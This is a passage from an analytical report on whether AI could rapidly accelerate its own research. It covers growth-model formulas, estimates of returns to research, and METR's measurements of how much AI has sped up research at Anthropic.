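The disagreement over σ matters most for very large increases in labour. With equal shares, a tenfold increase makes progress 2.4 times faster at σ = 0.71 and 3.2 times faster under Cobb-Douglas, while a millionfold increase makes it 5.6 and 1,000 times faster, respectively. At λ = 0.5, a million copies would give a company with 1,000 researchers a 32-fold increase in labour, which would make progress only 3.2 to 5.7 times faster. Duplicated work would therefore remove most of the gain before the value of σ made much difference.

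### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The thousandfold case also assumes that copies can do every part of a researcher's job. Tadepalli models what happens when they can't by dividing research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. In the usual formulas, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, but Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

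AI progress helps in two ways. Better *capability* lets AI systems do a larger share of the tasks, and better *efficiency* lets each chip produce more work on the tasks they can already do. The company needs both. If only efficiency improves, it gets huge amounts of some kinds of work but has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks.

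Even with unlimited copies, the people doing the remaining tasks set a ceiling on total research labour:

largest possible multiple of today's research labour = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, α is the share of the work that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily labour can replace experiment compute. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value taken from an economic model of automation. At that value, unlimited copies could multiply research labour by at most 6 if they can do half of the work, and by at most about 370 if they can do 90 per cent. A thousandfold increase would require them to be able to do more than about 93 per cent.

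That share could rise quickly. Tadepalli bases an estimate on METR's *time horizon*. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research consists of tasks with the same spread of lengths as METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the remaining work. AI systems would then go from doing half of the work to doing 93 per cent in under ten months. But METR's tests are well-defined tasks with clear endings. Choosing what to investigate next has no obvious length, so a longer horizon may be a poor guide to when AI could do it as well as the best people.

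Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both kinds of progress were fast enough for a software intelligence explosion in 49 per cent of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability. The paper also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration in many of the simulations that count as explosions.

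The earlier formula can combine both limits by using Tadepalli's ceiling for research labour, with equal shares for labour and experiment compute and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.83 between them. With unlimited copies, progress could then be at most 2.2 times faster if AI can do half of the work, about 8 times faster if it can do 90 per cent, and about 20 times faster if it can do 99 per cent.

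## Ideas that become harder to find

A company can find each improvement only once. AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, which Tadepalli counts among the field's easiest gains. A million copies would have to find other improvements, and if those are harder to find, each will take more research than the last, even if the copies work together perfectly and have all the chips they can use.

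*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this effect "fishing out". It depends on how much people have already found, so a company can't reduce it by organising its researchers better. Better organisation can reduce duplicated work, which depends on how many researchers are active at the same time. Fishing out largely determines whether AI progress would compound or fade (premise 4).

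### Eighteen times the researchers for the same progress

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They studied a range of industries, products and companies, and split progress in each into two parts:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. It measures growth directly, for example from the number of transistors that fit on a chip. It estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so that a pay rise doesn't look like extra research.

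The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping this up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity, or growth per researcher, was also falling everywhere else they looked.

But chips still improved enormously. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so each doubling of research produced about five doublings of transistors. Forethought gives similar figures for computing per dollar, about seven doublings for hardware in general and five for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though both may be somewhat high. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, so each doubling of research has produced less than one doubling of income per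 person. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, so to tell whether AI progress would compound, we need to know how much harder they become with each improvement.

### Problems with counting ideas and researchers

The main criticism of the study is that it measures progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary, agrees that progress is getting harder by this measure but questions the choice of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Under that benchmark, going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. If we counted the transistors added instead, today's researchers would look vastly more productive than those of the 1970s.

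Percentages are the right way to measure changes in the cost of running copies, because halving the cost doubles the number of copies a company can run, whether each one cost $1,000 a year or $1. It is much less clear what a percentage improvement in a model's intelligence would mean.

Counting researchers is also difficult. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If so, dividing spending by wages overstates how much research effort grew, and the study therefore overstates how quickly ideas have become harder to find.

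Improvements can also come from outside a field. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, which other people had spent decades working on. Counting only chess programmers leaves those people out, but counting everyone in AI includes thousands who contributed nothing to chess. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with the falling price of light, which they left out of their study because they couldn't construct a count that covered the research behind electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

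### When progress speeds up

Forethought uses a toy model to show how the pace of progress depends on both how fast the workforce grows and how fast ideas become harder to find. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

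Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, each later doubling takes less time than the one before. The two effects balance when each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

The general condition follows from Jones's growth model, with *A* now standing for the level of AI software. Dividing new ideas per year by the existing stock gives the growth rate:

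growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

As before, *L* is research labour and λ is the parallel exponent. The exponent β, which equals 1 − φ in the earlier version, describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of copies, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* gives:

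growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If it is smaller, growth slows down. Economists usually express this as a ratio, the *returns to research*:

*r* = λ / β

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, slows if *r* is below 1, and continues at a constant rate if *r* is exactly 1. When research and software both grow steadily, *r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past growth rates without knowing λ or β.

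If λ = 0.5 and *r* = 1.2, β is about 0.42. Each doubling of efficiency then makes the next one 2^0.42, or 1.33, times as hard. The doubled workforce searches 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 6 per cent less time than the last. If *r* = 0.8 instead, β is 0.625 and the next doubling is 1.54 times as hard, so it takes about 9 per cent more time.

After ten doublings, the software would be about a thousand times more efficient. The next doubling would then take 56 per cent as long as the first with *r* = 1.2, and 2.4 times as long with *r* = 0.8. Crossing the threshold therefore produces a gradual acceleration rather than a sudden explosion. With *r* = 1.2, progress would become ten times faster only after about 40 doublings, a trillionfold improvement in efficiency.

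The number of doublings this takes depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three fields of AI research, which gives an *r* of about 1.4. Progress then becomes ten times faster after only 8.5 doublings, or a 370-fold improvement. But a λ of 1.40 is far above the economists' estimates. It means that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, which makes no allowance for duplicated work. With the same *r* and a λ of 0.5, the same acceleration takes about 24 doublings, or a 15-million-fold improvement. Any forecast of how soon progress would take off therefore needs a value for λ as well as *r*.

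A company could avoid some of this loss by using the efficiency gains to make its copies faster instead of making more of them. If experiments kept up, doubling every copy's speed would double the pace of research whatever the value of λ. The growth rate would then vary as *A*^(1 − β), so progress would accelerate even with *r* = 0.8, and each doubling of *A* would take 23 per cent less time than the last. In practice, faster copies use chips less efficiently and their experiments still take time, so the true effect is probably somewhere in between.

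### Estimates of *r* for software

Researchers have estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Most of the figures below come from compilations by Tadepalli and Forethought.

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
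| Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI software, with hardware growing | none | 1–4 |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI software, with hardware fixed | none | 0.5–2 |
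| Tadepalli, 2026 | running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but of those with a range, only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models excludes values below 1. They measured research by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This counts a student who wrote one paper the same as someone who spent a career at a frontier company, and it misses work that companies keep secret.

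Tadepalli's estimate is the newest and uses the most relevant kind of efficiency. The number of copies a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to use a model, while the earlier estimates for image recognition, computer vision and language models measure how much it takes to train one. Tadepalli started from an estimate of the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which implies that efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year. That estimate was based on the prices of a few freely available models, adjusted for better hardware. Because the data were thin, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training, which brought the growth down to 2.5-fold a year.

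Over roughly the same period, staff numbers at frontier companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, *r*, is 1.07. Using the 3.2-fold figure alone would raise it to about 1.36. In Tadepalli's simulations, no run in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a software intelligence explosion, compared with 85 per cent of runs in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of how quickly models become cheaper to run would therefore resolve much of the uncertainty.

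Forethought's ranges depend more on judgement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson began with efficiency estimates like those in the table, then allowed for gains that those estimates miss. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, often improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. Eth and Davidson thought these and similar techniques might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities by another factor of two. This gave them a range of 1 to 4, which they halved to allow for fixed hardware. These adjustments are large enough to move most of the estimates from one side of 1 to the other.

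### Labour and compute grew together

Halving the range for fixed hardware was an attempt to address the biggest weakness in all these estimates, which is that AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Suppose the number of researchers doubled twice, compute doubled eight times and software efficiency doubled three times. If the added researchers produced all the efficiency gains, *r* is 1.5, but if they produced only half, *r* would be 0.75 once the supply of chips stopped growing.

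Separating the effects of the two inputs requires years in which one grew without the other, and there are hardly any. Whitfill and Wu compared spending on staff and chips instead, but the two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. The problem extends beyond AI. Erdil and colleagues found that in many fields, no available measure of research fits the history of progress significantly better than assuming research effort makes no difference. That assumption is obviously false, so the data must be too noisy or cover too short a period to reveal the effect.

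Chan and colleagues think this confusion makes *r* look too high. Some improvements, including the Transformer, help large models much more than small ones, so part of their benefit came from the growth in compute. Davidson adds that each increase in scale may have given researchers new easy discoveries, because nobody had designed algorithms for models that large before. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would run out of new sizes to explore.

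Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Putting the lower figure into Tadepalli's calculation reduces *r* from 1.07 to just under 0.5, which gives a rough idea of how much this difference matters. That value is probably too low, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would still be working on very large models, where researchers have had less time to find the easy improvements. The finding also covers mostly earlier years, when companies were hiring more slowly. Still, *r* on fixed hardware could be well below 1 even if every historical growth rate is correct.

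Davidson also gives a reason to make a smaller correction. If only near-frontier experiments matter, extra compute explains less of past progress, because it hasn't let companies run more of them. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running copies, which would at least show how that split has changed.

### How much efficiency is left to gain

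Even if *r* is above 1 today, it can't stay above 1 forever. At the physical limit of what a chip can do, no amount of research would improve the software, so *r* would be zero. It would fall below 1 before that, and progress would begin to slow while there were still improvements to find. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires that many doublings be possible before the limit gets close.

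Other kinds of software show that room for improvement can run out. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms for large problems, which found that nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Some algorithms stop improving because they already use the minimum amount of computation that has been proven necessary. For example, any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs at least a certain number of comparisons. Nobody has proved a useful minimum for training or running a language model.

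The human brain gives a rough idea of how efficient learning can be. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years, while training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or roughly 30 times as many. A model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have used about 3,000 times as many operations as the brain, so efficiency would have to double between 11 and 12 times to match the brain's.

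That would be more than enough for a tenfold acceleration, which takes 8.5 doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation. With *r* = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, progress would be only about twice as fast by then. The comparison could mislead in either direction. Counting operations from birth leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain beforehand. But Forethought argues that humans are probably just the first animals clever enough to do science, and there is no reason to think they learn as efficiently as possible.

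The brain is weaker evidence of how much less computing power copies could come to need. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, OpenAI's chips had the computing power of about 100,000 brains but could run 2.3 million digital workers at human speed. If a model that needed so little computing power could do a top researcher's job, it would already use far fewer operations than a brain, so the brain is no evidence that the number could fall further.

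Time also limits how far the acceleration can go. Taken literally, the formula makes software infinitely good on a particular date whenever *r* is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this to the assumption that improvements feed back into research continuously. In reality they arrive in rounds, because someone has to develop each improvement and build it into a system before the copies can benefit. Ord proves that if rounds have a minimum length, progress can still be faster than exponential but can't become infinite by any date. A minimum of one week would allow only 52 rounds a year, so the pace of progress would depend heavily on the size of the improvement in each round.

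### Smarter researchers instead of more of them

Bloom and colleagues studied human researchers. As problems got harder, the chip industry hired more people, who were no cleverer than their predecessors. AI researchers could become more capable as well as more numerous, which might offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas in a way that hiring never did.

To include this in the formula, suppose research labour rises as *A* to the power γ, where γ is above 1 if better software also makes each copy a better researcher. Progress then accelerates when γ × *r* is above 1, so with *r* = 0.8, γ has to be more than 1.25. If each doubling of efficiency also made each copy a fifth more productive, labour would rise 2.4-fold per doubling, which is just enough (γ ≈ 1.26).

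Ord argues that models based only on efficiency describe a "labour explosion" and set something of a lower bound, because a developer can also make its systems more intelligent. If some ideas are out of reach for ordinary researchers, a smarter AI system could find many that people had missed but that it finds easy.

However, a company that learns to train models with half the compute must choose between training the old model more cheaply and training a better one for the same price. The better model may be larger, in which case each copy would cost more to run and the company could afford fewer. γ could then be below 1 unless the copies' quality rose enough to make up for their smaller number. Nobody has measured how many ordinary researchers a given improvement in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency,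 an assumption they call potentially questionable.

Tadepalli's results suggest that smarter models can't make up for slow gains in efficiency. Capability improves more than three times as fast as the model requires, while efficiency improves only just fast enough. But this partly reflects Tadepalli's definitions, which count doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, not capability. The efficiency data mostly track the cost of reaching a fixed score, so they leave out the value of work that is much better than the score requires. If copies became much better at coming up with research ideas, the true *r* could be higher than 1.07.

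Better judgement about which ideas to test would also help, but only up to a point. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems can already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. If one experiment in ten succeeds today, perfect predictions would let a company get the same number of successes from a tenth of the experiments. The company could make that gain only once. With β = 0.625, six doublings of efficiency would make the next doubling more than ten times as hard, which would cancel out the tenfold gain. To keep up with the rising difficulty after that, the copies would have to think of better ideas to test.

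## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies have been adding machine labour to their research teams much faster than they could hire people. Their results are the first real test of how much progress speeds up when research labour increases. Both the increase in labour and the speedup are hard to measure, because people are poor judges of how much faster they work with AI and progress in AI has no agreed unit.

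### Timing people and asking them

In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower, although the developers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is now useful mostly as evidence that developers' own estimates of their speedup can be wrong.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably gained the most from it, so their absence would make AI look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

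Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's judgement. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked about speed and value separately, because a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about the value of their work in three ways, and the median reported increases were smaller, from 1.4 to 2 times.

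Two of the value questions roughly correspond to serial and parallel labour. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire instead. METR expected higher answers to the question about copies, since dividing work among people makes it less efficient, but didn't clearly find this. That is weak evidence that the loss of efficiency is small, but it seems more likely that people can't answer such questions precisely enough to reveal it.

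METR also found reasons to think the answers were too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

A newer method gives everyone the same task and measures how far they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

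Because everyone uses AI, this design doesn't drive away people who refuse to work without it. It also prevents participants from inflating the result by taking on extra tasks of little value. But it measures only the gain from one model to the next, so the gain over working without AI should be larger. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical goal. It counted only active human time, and halving that time doesn't double the pace of a project if the researcher still has to wait two days for a training run.

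### Eight times as much code

Companies also record what their staff produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. In Kwa's simplest model, which has the same Cobb-Douglas form as the earlier formula for labour and compute:

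researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work.

The estimated uplift depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend most of the time they saved on other things, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times faster. That would give an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold gain in coding speed would be enough, and the uplift would be about 3.1. In another version, AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between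 2.3 and 2.7.

If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most have doubled their code output. They produced eight times as much, so other work can't be that strict a bottleneck, provided the extra code was worth writing.

That condition may not hold. Kwa considers three ways the true uplift could be below 2:

- **Longer code.** In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range would cut Anthropic's increase from 8 to about 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.
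- **Barely useful code.** Kwa's colleagues at METR now produce things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.
- **Poor use of time.** Researchers may write more code than the work needs because doing it with AI is fun.

Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely and suggests about 2.5 as a central estimate. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and only Claude checked the mathematics. The true figure could also be higher. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

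Anthropic's surveys of its own staff gave larger numbers. In March 2026, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and how the questions were framed.

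Kwa used Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to convert researcher uplift into the overall pace of research. An uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. So Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall rate of progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of progress came seven months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff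 numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup had been 1.3x or 3x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the conclusion was not unanimous.

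The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices matter as much. An index like this needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, because a five-point rise at the top of the scale may not reflect as much progress as one lower down. Brinsa reports that METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing this assumption, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The data therefore don't clearly show how large the acceleration is, which is a separate question from what caused it.

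When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

The index also provides little evidence about research judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes separate tests in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". At Anthropic, METR therefore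 mostly measured the effect of giving human researchers very good assistants, which is only indirect evidence about copies that could replace those researchers.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to keep other developers from learning how to speed up. METR could describe only the kinds of evidence removed, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the questions that matter most for this report.

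There are some reasons to trust it. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it disclosed facts that reflect badly on the process. For example, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also saw results for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them, but it didn't test those models itself. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

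Anthropic's own figures were similar, but its public wording was more cautious. In an August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

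The result surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR tentatively judged that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

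Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Public data suggest a different explanation. In reply to the METR report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's scores began rising faster in a similar way about a year later, so Anthropic may simply have started using this kind of training on a large scale later than OpenAI.

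This is a serious objection because OpenAI's faster pace lasted, which shows that a new training method can speed up progress for a long time. A lasting acceleration therefore isn't in itself a sign that AI is doing the research. It is also odd that each company shows only one doubling. If coding agents were enough to double Anthropic's pace, they should have given OpenAI a second boost, unless Anthropic's internal models were much more useful. But METR had seen Anthropic's internal data and still gave AI most of the credit for the current pace. Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence rules out nostalgebraist's explanation.

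Anthropic's models may also have made a single large jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted well. A jump without faster progress afterwards is harder to defend. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue for it from the public models alone, but that the newer internal models don't fit it, and that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. With so few models, it is easy to find several lines that fit.

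### From a doubling of progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have more than doubled research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, uses three steps to estimate the increase.

The first step is to separate software progress from growth in training compute. Better software can't speed up that growth, so faster software progress has to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose software and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, software would have to contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If software had contributed two thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the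 acceleration and AI's part in it.

Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which research labour and experiment compute are equally important. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that makes progress twice as fast also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast. Hiring and growth in compute used to keep up with the rising difficulty, but they haven't doubled their pace. AI therefore has to supply more and more labour to keep progress at its new rate. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, but stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

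In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the match surprisingly close, but it is weak support. Staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR's own survey also suggests that such answers measure speed more than value.

Cotra's result depends heavily on the second step. If labour's exponent is 0.7, the top of Greenblatt's range, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster takes only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour, but at 0.3, the bottom of the range, it takes 10 to 39 times as much. The result also depends on the size of the acceleration. If progress were only 1.4 times faster, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the same reasoning with Cotra's square root would give only 2 to 3.2 times as much labour, before allowing for harder ideas. Kwa found roughly the same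 multiple from the code.

If ten times the labour only doubles progress, the exponent is 0.30, far below proportional. With a parallel exponent (λ) of 0.5, a tenfold serial uplift would have the same effect as 100 times the staff, which lowers the exponent to 0.15, close to the 0.17 implied by Aschenbrenner's forecast. But Cotra's estimate can't confirm that returns are this low, because Cotra assumed less than proportional returns to labour in making it. Testing that assumption would require measuring labour and progress separately.

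By Kwa's account, Anthropic's code output per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, so it more than tripled in half a year. Yet nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's public scores as rising along a roughly straight line since the break in late 2025. If so, the figures weakly suggest that a large increase in code did little to speed up progress further. Cotra's third step would explain this, since the extra work may have gone into offsetting the rising difficulty. Much of the code may also have been of little use, or the improvements it made possible may not yet have reached a finished model. The scores are too few and too noisy to show which explanation is right.

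### Extra chips as part of the explanation

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old pace. Tadepalli doubts this. If AI lets researchers test many more ideas, each chip that runs those tests becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have a strong reason to give its researchers more chips. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would then be due to the extra chips.

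Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with research compute to the power 0.45. If AI multiplies labour by the same factor as the company multiplies research compute, labour produces 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to the 80 per cent that METR credited to AI, attributing 44 percentage points to AI labour and 36 to extra research compute. The other 20 per cent remains unexplained.

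METR's finding on training compute is inconclusive because it doesn't show whether experiment compute grew faster. METR also reported no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can get more chips when it needs them. Some of METR's interviews suggest the same. One researcher said that only ideas and compute, and no longer code, were limiting the work.

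Tadepalli's account would also make the other measurements easier to reconcile. If software used to contribute half of Anthropic's progress, software progress must be 2.6 times as fast to account for 80 per cent of a doubling. By Greenblatt's formula, that takes 5.7 times the labour if research compute stays on its old path, but only 2.6 times if compute rises by the same factor as labour. An uplift of 2.6 is close to Kwa's estimate for the second quarter, but that was several months before METR finished its work, and uplift had probably risen by then.

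The argument has several weak points:

- **Nobody outside has seen the increase.** Tadepalli infers that Anthropic must have expanded its research compute because it would have been sensible to. Ordinary growth isn't enough, either. Research compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the earlier rate of progress. To explain an acceleration, it has to have grown faster than before.
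- **Chips may get more expensive.** Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. This is probably false, since a company has to outbid other buyers or take chips from its customers. A rising cost would make a company add fewer chips, so AI labour would deserve more of the credit. But to get back to METR's 80 per cent, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share would stay below 75 per cent even with a fourfold rise.
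- **Companies may be slow to move chips.** For AI to deserve the full 80 per cent, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company whose managers must think about compute constantly.
- **Labour may matter more than the formula allows.** If labour accounted for 90 per cent of research output and compute for 10, METR's figure would be nearly right. But Epoch's estimates suggest that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which is hard to explain if labour matters that much more.

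Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI causing the acceleration. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made them more useful, the acceleration would not have happened without AI, so it is reasonable to credit AI with the gains from both labour and compute. Tadepalli's division between the two is more useful for the argument about copies, because a company with a million copies and a fixed stock of chips gains the labour but can't add compute to match it.

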